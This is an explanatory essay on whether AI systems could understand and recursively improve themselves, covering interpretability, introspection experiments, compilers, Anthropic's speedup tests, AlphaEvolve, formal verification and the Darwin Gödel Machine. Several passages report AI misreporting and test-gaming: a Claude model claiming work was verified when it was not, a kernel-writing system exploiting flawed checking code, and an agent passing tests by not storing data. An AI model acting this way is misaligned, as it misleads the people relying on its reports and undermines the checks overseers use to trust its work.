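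Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs an idealised machine that is capable of logic and arithmetic and knows its own code, which philosophers have argued is impossible. The machine cannot also know that everything it knows is true, but that restriction is acceptable for engineering purposes.

### Why a description is not enough

The 41-character program contains a perfect description of itself but cannot do anything with it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) proves that any system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself, and warns against confusing determinism with predictability. A system may have a complete description of the fixed rules it follows and still have no faster way to find out what it will do than to run.

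Zhang and colleagues try to derive self-improvement from self-description. In their scheme, the procedure f simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the result and rewrites the program based on the score. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that there is a program that does all this to itself. But the theorem does not establish whether the scores measure anything useful or whether the rewriting is any good, and Zhang and colleagues accept that actual performance depends on both.

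They also prove that such a program can reach other programs through a finite series of changes. One procedure in their appendix steps through every possible string of characters in order of length. It would eventually produce any improvement, but a standard keyboard can type about 10^198 different strings of 100 characters, so a better program can be reachable without being practical to find.

Prediction also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Solves more problems than the old version" is such a property, so no general test for improvement exists. Human programmers face the same limit, but they need to judge only particular programs, which they can test on some cases. An AI can test an altered copy of itself in the same way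 and learn how the copy behaves in those cases. Whether a proof could cover the remaining cases is a separate question.

### The argument that no mind can understand itself

The physicist Emerson M. Pugh is credited with saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by Pugh's son George, who remembered hearing it around 1938.

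Ted Chiang supports the same doubt with the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons but still do not fully understand its behaviour. The writer Luke Muehlhauser cites an estimate of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain, some 285 million times as many.

The worm is a good example of a description that does not allow prediction, but the description is also incomplete. A map of connections omits how strongly each one acts and how chemical signals alter it. Researchers who study a neural network on a computer can read every weight exactly, run the network a million times on the same input, and change one number and then change it back. Nobody can do this with a worm, so the example overstates the difficulty for an AI, though it does illustrate that access to every part does not amount to understanding.

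Pugh's saying depends on the assumption that a single mind must grasp all of itself at once. People don't understand other complicated things that way. *When Machines Improve Machines* gives Ramez Naam's example of the chip-maker Intel, where large teams and their computer programs design processors together. Each engineer needs to understand only one part and how it connects to its neighbours, and can look up the rest.

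Written records and colleagues also make up for the limits of individual memory. The technologist J. Storrs Hall observes in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but there seems to be no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn in the long run.

An AI could assemble such a community quickly. Loosemore and Goertzel note that people cannot copy a skilled adult, whereas an AGI that became a world expert in some field could be copied any number of times. A thousand copies have a thousand times the memory and working hours of one, while the design they study stays the same size. Pugh's saying is about one brain understanding itself, so it hardly applies to a thousand copies studying the design of one.

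In Hall's account, however, an individual can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, but the scientific community escapes because other people think differently. Exact copies of an AI would tend to get stuck in the same place. Nathan Lambert expects a similar problem, arguing in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that thousands of similar agents draw on the same range of ideas and so repeat one another. Training the copies on different problems might help, though two copies that each understand one module can still both miss a fault in how the modules interact.

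### Seed AI and Hall's threshold

Loosemore and Goertzel say that their self-understanding, human-level AGI might be called a "seed AGI", but they prefer the less dramatic name. The term "seed AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined it in a 2007 passage quoted in Interconnects as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He added that the method does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because its benefits begin only once the system has some intelligence to apply.

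Yudkowsky's definition makes self-understanding a goal of the design, while Loosemore and Goertzel expect it to follow from general ability. A system not designed to be understood could therefore meet their definition but not his.

Both definitions leave open how far the improvement would go. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this level "universality", by analogy with the point at which a simple computer can run any program. He warned that reaching human level would not establish universality. Even if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI can build another, it does not follow that either can build something better.

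Hall found three main arguments against such a level:

- No known animal has it. A chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long it works, and humans do not go through runaway self-improvement either.
- Decades of attempts had failed. The best known were Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well and then ran out of steam.
- A program that learns quickly must favour some kinds of answer over others, and the stronger its bias, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

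Hall countered these with evolution and science. Evolution also searches among variations and builds on what it finds, so it should have stalled at single-celled life for the same reason AM did, but it didn't. Hall inferred that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms grow more complex, and that a program might use it too. He found the argument from science the most compelling. The scientific community can correct its members' biases and has improved itself exponentially, so a machine that imitated the whole community could too.

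This is decent evidence that learning has no low ceiling. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because scientists' brains stayed the same while their instruments and methods improved and their numbers grew greatly. Hall thought unlimited feedback could begin only once there was a community of human-level AIs that had reached the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than some people imagined.

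Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own operation and use the simulation to guide its changes. They base this on an analogy with von Neumann's idea of a complexity threshold, below which machines could build only simpler machines and above which they could build more complex ones. They prove part of the conjecture for idealised, self-contained programs. The proof does not establish that an AI in a research laboratory needs a complete model of itself, because such an AI is not self-contained. It can consult a stored copy of its design and measure its successors on outside tests.

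### Readable code, unreadable weights

The theorems above treat an AI as a program whose text determines what it does. An AI can read a neural network's training code as easily as engineers can, but most of what the network learns is stored in its weights. *In Defense of Superintelligence* quotes an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Yudkowsky compared the engineers' work to making a planter and the AI to the plant that grows in it.

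An AI with access to its own weights could get a complete description of them by copying a file, without needing a quine. Reading the file is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the weights are orders of magnitude larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once. A network with a trillion weights that could take in a million numbers at a time would have to read its weights in a million batches, and the numbers would have no labels.

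They also found no established evidence that AI models in use can access or control their own weights. Existing self-modifying systems usually change something other than the weights. The Gödel Agent, for example, edits the code that directs a language model but not the model itself.

Bishop points out that people know how to train a neural network but mostly cannot explain why its weights give a particular answer. An AI that understood its design as well as its makers do would therefore not necessarily understand its weights.

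### What researchers can read inside a network

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers, with some success. *J-Space* (2026) describes earlier work in which Anthropic researchers traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, including reasoning steps that never appear in its text and the planning of lines of poetry.

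In a 2025 experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, Ferrando and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that distinguish names a model knows facts about from names it does not. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often the model made up facts. Examining the network's interior had allowed people to predict what a change would do. An AI would need this kind of understanding to redesign itself, but the experiment covered only one narrow behaviour.

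In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes their method, which measures the average effect of a piece of internal activity on the model's later words across many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers compare these concepts to the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and reason with deliberately, while most of the brain's processing runs automatically and people can't access it.

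If they are right, asking a model how it works can reveal only a small part of the answer, even if its replies are honest and clear. People can similarly explain only a small part of how their own brains work.

### What models report about themselves

Several experiments have tested whether a model has any access to its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour significantly better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on information its past behaviour did not reveal.

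Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. They asked 21 language models to judge, for instance, whether sentences were grammatical, and compared these judgments with the probabilities the models gave the sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In another test, models could estimate one of their own operating settings, but they estimated another model's just as well. Agreement between a model's words and its behaviour may therefore come from general knowledge of how such models behave.

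Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method, called concept injection. He took the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's activity, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials without being trained to, and less advanced models did much worse.

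*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's four conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that changing the state changes the report. The influence must stay inside the model, which excludes a model that infers its state from something odd in its own earlier output. And the report must come from an internal representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The study altered a model's internal states while keeping the visible text identical, and found evidence that the alterations caused the reports.

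*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews work by other researchers who repeated the injection result in openly available models and raised doubts about what it means. One worry is that the injection might produce a correct answer without involving the state the answer is about. Lederman and Mahowald found that noticing an injection and naming its content are separate abilities. Models often detected that something was wrong but then made up what it was, so an engineer could use their reports to notice a problem but could not rely on them to identify it.

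*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) gives a mostly negative result. The researchers put models into an internal state associated with pain, which changed the models' behaviour and was still detectable at the point where a model forms its answer. They could also train a model to name the state without error. Without that training, though, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

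A model can contain information about itself, and even act on it, without being able to report it. The injection results suggest that some models can report a little of this information, but noticing one disturbance in five is far too unreliable to guide a redesign. The tests also don't address the skill that a redesign would need, because knowing that the concept of bread is currently active doesn't show which of a trillion weights should change.

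An AI that cannot introspect could still study itself by examining a copy with the same instruments that human researchers use, and it could run many more experiments than they can. If it were good at research, it might also improve the instruments, so the present state of interpretability is a poor guide to what an AGI could eventually learn about its weights.

### Improvement without understanding

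AI has improved for years without understanding its own design, and training works even if nobody knows what any weight does. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, makes this the main objection to his argument. It argues that the chief way to raise an AI's intelligence is to add compute, and that engineers need not understand the resulting network. Evolution also produced human brains without understanding anything.

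Trial and error can also improve the training process. Lambert describes autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents run experiments on their own to lower a model's error on a test. The agents can keep any change that lowers the error, whether or not they can explain it. Similarly, Claude made a small training program 52 times as fast without needing to know what the trained weights meant.

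Understanding still shortens the search. If one change in 1,000 improves a model and each trial takes an hour, blind search needs 1,000 hours per improvement on average. If some insight into the system raises the success rate to one in ten, the average falls to ten hours. Improvement happens either way, but when each trial is an expensive training run, the difference could determine whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

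Trial and error also needs a reliable measure of success. Lambert thinks autoresearch will run into trouble here. A model that makes fewer errors on one test is often no more useful to people, and in his view the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which no single score measures. He remembers similar excitement about automated design between 2017 and 2022, when he was a doctoral student, and says it never changed his job.

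Systems that improve themselves show the same dependence. In one method that Zhang and colleagues review, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Another study they review found that models often made their answers worse when they revised them without outside feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, keeps improving by testing new versions on benchmarks that people designed. These systems rely on measurement instead of understanding, and they can improve only what someone has found a way to measure.

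### What remains of the prerequisite

Loosemore and Goertzel justify their prerequisite by arguing that without an AGI able to work in a research laboratory, there would be "just growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly humans can think. This is a good reason to require an AI that can replace human researchers, but not one that understands itself, because those researchers already improve networks whose weights they cannot read. An AI could do their job by choosing training methods, running experiments and judging the results, with no more insight into its own weights than they have.

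Stated this way, the prerequisite is easier to meet, but it gives the tool-access argument less support. That argument assumes an AI that understands its software as well as a human can. Humans understand training code well, so an AI that matched them would have a strong start. But they understand the weights so little that an AI could match them and still have almost nothing to work with. To work on its weights, the AI would have to learn things about its own design that no human yet knows, or make do with training and testing.

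## What direct use of compilers and interpreters adds

An AI that improves itself by testing changes to its code needs a compiler or interpreter to run them. Human programmers have had these tools for decades, so merely having them gives an AI no advantage. Loosemore and Goertzel claim that an AGI "may be able to interface directly" with interpreters and other programming software in ways that a brain cannot, but they do not explain what this would provide. The advantage could be speed, more attempts, memory, or a closer connection than a screen and keyboard allow.

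The proposed closer connection to compilers and interpreters amounts to little in present systems. A coding agent writes a command as text, and another program runs it and returns the result as text. A programmer at a command line exchanges much the same text with the same compiler. The agent reads and writes faster, but the compiler is still separate from its thinking, as it is from the programmer's.

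### The loop of editing and measuring

Much of the work of improving a program is a loop. The programmer edits the source code, compiles it, runs the result, measures whether it still works and how long it takes, and then keeps the change or throws it away. (With an interpreter, the compiling step drops out.)

An AI can write an edit in seconds, though it still has to think of a good one. Compiling and running the program take as long for an AI as for a person, because the same computer does the work. The AI can then read in full thousands of lines of output that a person would skim. It can also store every version it has tried, along with the measurements, and start the next round without a break.

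The advantage an AI gains from using compilers and interpreters directly depends on how long the program takes to run. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to think of a change, type it and read the result, and an AI needs one minute. If the program compiles and runs in a minute, the person finishes a round in 21 minutes and the AI in two, so the AI can try about ten times as many changes in the same time. If the program takes ten hours, the person needs 620 minutes and the AI 601, and the advantage almost disappears. The AI could start many runs at once, but so could the person, and both would need extra computers.

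Claude had a favourable feedback loop when it debugged crashes at Anthropic, because each trial was quick and a crash is easy to recognise. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work the company would normally expect.

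An AI with access to these tools may not use them. In June 2026 Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses by its staff of a nearly finished version of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one, Claude changed a program that reports revenue, checked the code without running it, and told the user it had verified the change "end-to-end". The user ran the program and it failed immediately. The company counted 16 cases in which Claude described work as done or verified when it was not, and 41 in which it stated an unverified guess as fact.

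Stored memory has the same weakness. Another user's project notes recorded which tool to use to screenshot a website. Claude found the note only after building a different tool, which risked taking control of the user's browser during a video meeting. These failures show that a tool helps an AI only if it has the judgement to use it, though a self-understanding, human-level AGI would presumably make fewer such mistakes than a current model.

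### A compiler that compiles itself

The best-known argument that programming tools cannot drive an intelligence explosion comes from Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He imagines a programmer with a compiler, CompilerZero, that runs slowly and produces slow programs. She writes the source code for a better compiler and compiles it with CompilerZero. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but runs slowly, because CompilerZero made it. She then uses CompilerOne to compile its own source code, which produces CompilerTwo.

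| Program | Made by | How it runs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | An earlier programmer | Slowly | Slow programs |
| CompilerOne | CompilerZero | Slowly | Fast programs |
| CompilerTwo | CompilerOne | Fast | Fast programs |

A program improved itself to produce CompilerTwo. But if the programmer gives CompilerTwo the same source code, it only makes another copy of itself, so further passes will change nothing.

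To see why, call the new source code S and the translation method it describes T. Applying T to S gives a program, T(S). CompilerOne follows T, so compiling S with it produces T(S), which is CompilerTwo. CompilerTwo is a faithful translation of S, so it also follows T, and compiling S with it produces T(S) again, only faster. The developers of the GCC compiler use this fact as a check. They build the compiler three times in a row, and if the second and third versions differ, they know something has gone wrong.

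Yudkowsky pointed out an exception in 2008. A compiler that searches for improvements until it runs out of time would find more of them if it ran faster. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the faster version finds 20 per cent more improvement, the total gain rises to 24 per cent. It then rises to 24.8 and levels off at 25, because each pass adds only a fifth as much as the one before.

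In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from that year, Yudkowsky compared the self-compiling compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. To make it grow exponentially, they would have to keep reinvesting the interest in more bonds. A program would likewise have to use each improvement to find another, which a compiler cannot do because it never changes S.

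Compiling a compiler with itself can make it faster once, but further gains require changes to its source code. If a programmer thinks of a new way to make programs faster and writes it into the source code, the compiler has something new to translate and the process starts again. Chiang notes that compilers have improved greatly since the 1960s and that human programmers made all of that progress, which he takes as a precedent for AI. But Loosemore and Goertzel assume that an AGI can redesign its own software, so it would do the programmer's job as well as the compiler's. The example therefore does not establish that an AGI would stop improving where a compiler does.

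### Tools for building better tools

People have also tried to improve themselves by building tools that help them build tools. In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over what to conclude from such attempts. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which keeps its inventions to itself and uses them to improve its own tools until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

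Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Six years later his team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. These inventions brought people into closer contact with their computers, the kind of advantage Loosemore and Goertzel expect an AGI to have. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made its members radically productive, even at improving the tools. He thought a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

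Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly into further invention. To tell whether a tool has a strong effect, he proposed imagining a sudden change in its quality. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years out of date, the time needed to double the number of transistors on a chip would rise from 18 months to 19, and that with computers from ten years in the future it would fall to 17. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many of them together, though he admitted he did not know how much computing the work required.

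Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where Engelbart's team had failed. Yudkowsky answered that engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them, because improving the computer then changes the engineers' own thinking. This defends the possibility of an explosion, but not the tool-access argument, since the benefit comes from a better or faster thinker rather than a better connection to the tools. Yudkowsky also observed that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round needs a new idea.

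An AI might still find the thousands of small insights Hanson had in mind much faster than a community of people does. Experiments with AI models give some indication of how much faster.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in the test in which Claude had sped up training code by a factor of about 3 in 2025 and about 52 in 2026. The attempts had run on different processors, and training time depends on the processor. The company repeated the test for its recent models on one type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model.

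| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup on a fixed processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 69.61 |

Anthropic elsewhere gave a figure of 52 for Mythos Preview, which falls between the two in the table. The trend is clear whichever figure is right. On the fixed processor, the best result rose more than seventeenfold in about a year.

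Opus 4.8 did much worse than the model before it, although its best attempts were nearly as good. It usually judged the result sufficient after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped. Much of the gain therefore comes from doing more rounds, which takes little effort for an AI that is inclined to continue.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Mythos 5's roughly 70-fold speedup was about 17 times as large as a skilled person's fourfold gain, but the human figure covers only eight hours of work, and a person might find much more in a week. Another of Anthropic's tests includes estimates for up to 40 hours of human effort. In that test, Mythos 5 made a kernel, a short program that does heavy arithmetic on a specialised chip, run 431 times as fast. Anthropic equates a speedup of 200 with eight hours of human effort and one of 300 with 40 hours, so the large multiple mostly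 reflects how slow the original code was.

On a third task, writing a compiler for a new programming language, Mythos 5 passed 85.3 per cent of the complex tests, up from 77.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic equates a score of 90 per cent with 40 hours of human work. This was the only task in the set on which Mythos 5 did not reach the top human threshold.

The training test also doesn't measure whether each improvement helps produce the next, which is the part of self-improvement that matters most to an explosion. Every model starts from the same slow code, so Mythos 5 did not build on what Mythos Preview had found. Neither model became better at programming by succeeding at the test.

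### Speeding up the code that companies use

Engineers at AI companies have already spent years making their real training code fast, so an AI has fewer improvements left to find. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better versions of such code. People give it a program and an automatic scoring method. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs each new version, scores it, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes.

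AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up an important kernel used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. It sped up another kernel by up to 32.5 per cent, this one for FlashAttention, a widely used method for one of the main calculations in a language model.

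A saving of 1 per cent is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is far from a factor of 70. The difference between 23 and 1 per cent shows how little one improvement can do by itself. Judging from these figures, the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only about 5 per cent. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.

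Better code can also speed up the same calculation on the same chips only so much. Meta reported that it used 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' theoretical peak when it trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Perfect code could therefore have sped up that training by a factor of at most about 2.6. For a laboratory, the full speedup would be equivalent to having 2.6 times as many chips, which would be very useful, but the laboratory could make this gain only once.

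A better algorithm can escape this limit by reaching the same answer in fewer steps, and its advantage may grow with the size of the problem. AlphaEvolve also found an algorithm of this kind, which multiplies two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a standard method from 1969 needs 49. The new method is a real mathematical discovery, but the gain in speed is small: it would save about 12 per cent of the multiplications when applied repeatedly to grids 4,096 numbers wide.

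Larger gains usually require changing what the program computes, for example by using less precise arithmetic or a different learning method. These changes alter the output, and checking the new network can take a full training run.

### Who sets the goal

In all of these tests, people chose speed as the goal, defined what counted as a correct result, and supplied the scoring method, so the AI did not have to decide these things.

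A long search can also find flaws in the code that scores the results. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the work properly, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the checking code. An AI is more likely to come across such a flaw the more versions it tries, so good checks matter more when it can try many versions quickly.

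Chiang also argues that the more a programmer knows about how people will use a program, the better she can optimise it. Compilers for Halide, a language only for image processing, match or beat human experts, whereas compilers for general-purpose languages have trouble doing so. Chiang infers that a general AI will be hard to optimise, because nobody knows in advance what it will have to do.

This is much less of a problem for speed than he suggests. A general AI may face any question, but its network answers each one with the same few kinds of arithmetic, which its designers know exactly. AlphaEvolve could speed up Gemini's kernel without any information about what people would ask Gemini. The argument is stronger when the aim is better reasoning, because improvement on problems nobody has thought of yet is harder to score than the speed of a known calculation.

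Agents can make progress on goals other than speed if someone provides a way to score it. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Agents running on Claude designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents had improved the score much more than the supervision it was supposed to measure.

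By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running its automated research tasks on new models, because recent ones had passed the best human results on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead includes an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The new model did much better than its predecessors in a contest to train a small language model quickly, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that such models are especially strong when success can be measured clearly and feedback is plentiful. METR suspects that in much AI research feedback is scarcer and more expensive, and that progress depends more on foresight and on researchers' ability to devise their own tests.

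### How much the tools contribute

Some evidence suggests that direct access to tools matters in itself. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude began to work alone for longer. Removing a person from the loop is close to what Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind. But the models also improved over the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each change contributed.

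The training-speed test comes closer to separating the effect of tool access from that of the models' ability. Opus 4 and Mythos 5 could both edit the code, run it, time it and try again, which let them quickly find out which of their own ideas worked. Opus 4 made the code 4 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it 70 times as fast. Since both had the same kind of access, most of the difference must come from the models' own ability and persistence.

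This supports a limited form of the tool-access argument. An AI that can run and measure its own code can go well beyond what people achieve in a working day, at least on tasks with quick and reliable tests. The effect on AI research as a whole has been much smaller. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that AI assistance was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. It reached a similar conclusion in September, but by then it saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

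Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI would by definition have the judgement that current models lack, so it would be better at choosing what to try. But a human-level researcher with a faster programming loop would still have to wait for the same training runs as everyone else, and a hundredfold gain would have to come from better ideas about what to run.

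## What formal verification can prove about an improved AI

Loosemore and Goertzel also expect an AGI to work directly with formal verification tools. These could save it some waiting, because a proof can cover untested inputs and be checked without running the program. But a proof can only establish something that someone has stated precisely, which is easy for some improvements and so far impossible for others.

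### A faster sorting routine

Formal verification requires a specification of what a program must do, a proof that the program does it, and a proof checker to confirm that the proof is valid. Suppose an AI sorts lists of numbers by insertion, placing each number in order among those already sorted. For a million numbers, this can take about 500 billion comparisons. The AI proposes switching to merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Merge sort needs about 20 million comparisons.

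The specification is that both routines give the same output for every list. In Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs, it takes one line:

```
theorem same_output (xs : List Nat) : fastSort xs = slowSort xs
```

The proof begins by showing that merge sort returns the original numbers in ascending order. This is true of a list with no numbers or only one. For a longer list, if merge sort works on all shorter lists, then both halves come back sorted. The smaller of the two front numbers is therefore always the smallest one left, and merging puts the whole list in order by taking that number each time. By induction, merge sort works for lists of any length. A similar argument shows that insertion sort also returns the original numbers in ascending order. Since a collection of numbers has only one ascending order, the two outputs are identical.

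The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This takes no insight, so the checker can be a small program. A proof that passes is equally reliable no matter who wrote it or how, so an AI could find proofs by guesswork. The checker itself can have faults, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug of this kind in Lean. One safeguard is to use several checkers, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. Lean (2026), a presentation about the language, lists independent versions written in three programming languages.

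A careless specification is a greater danger. If the specification for a sorting routine required only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

### Rewrites that break nothing

The main benefit of verification is that an AI can rewrite its code without the risk of introducing errors that go unnoticed. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times as fast by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. Undetected failures were also the main reason agents in Pan and colleagues' study did worse on their own earlier code.

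Small risks add up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, 100 rewrites would have a 63 per cent chance of introducing at least one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, warns that such faults could accumulate until the AI misjudges its successors. A proof for each rewrite prevents these faults, at least in the behaviour that the specification covers.

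Agents have already used proofs in this way on lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing any data at any setting and then decompressing it returns the original, as long as the limit on the output size is large enough. The agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and each change had to come with a working proof. Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version in Rust, although other libraries were faster. The theorem doesn't cover speed or compressed size, and even a program that stored its input uncompressed would satisfy it, so the agents needed benchmarks as well as proofs.

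The blog Structure and Guarantees argues that formal specifications would let organisations regenerate all their code routinely without anyone auditing it. That would relieve the bottleneck in human code review, though someone would still have to review the specifications.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the idea to its limit. His theoretical machine can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, which in his main example is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It works as follows:

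1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and what it may assume about its surroundings.
2. While the problem solver runs, the searcher tries out programs that generate candidate rewrites and proofs about them.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now would give higher expected utility than keeping the present program.
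4. When it finds one, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace anything, including the searcher and the axioms.

If the machine keeps its present program, it also continues the search. The proof must therefore show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later, which prevents the machine from accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one. The proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one part of the searcher, where the benefit over a long life easily outweighs the moment it takes to make the change.

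Most useful rewrites are much harder to justify. To prove that a new learning method is better, the machine would have to derive from its axioms how the method will perform in every situation it might meet and how it will affect later rewrites. The initial search is also extremely slow, because it gives each proof-generating program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with ten instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^20, so finding it could take 10^20 times as long as running it. The machine could speed up the search, but only after proving the change worthwhile. A modern language model would guess far better, but it would still have difficulty predicting a lifetime's results from axioms.

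Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. This does not worry him, because he thinks humans could not do much in such cases either. But AI researchers have improved neural networks for years by trying changes that nobody could prove would help.

### Testing in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving system that works by trial and error. They argue that proving a change will help is impossible in practice, even when the change is simple. An extra testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

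The system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

A run on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, took about two weeks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems, up from 20 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included finer control over file editing and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

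Self-modification seems to have contributed to these gains, because progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. Keeping weaker versions also helped, since the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents and would have been discarded under a rule that accepted only immediate gains. The improvements carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 per cent of the problems with the original agent's code and 59.5 per cent with the best agent's.

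But a higher test score can come from luck rather than improvement. On a set of 60 problems, an agent that can solve half of all such problems will typically score about six percentage points too high or too low. The system also relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tests is better at improving itself. It left the language model unchanged, so its gains came from using the same model better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave retraining the model to future work because of the cost.

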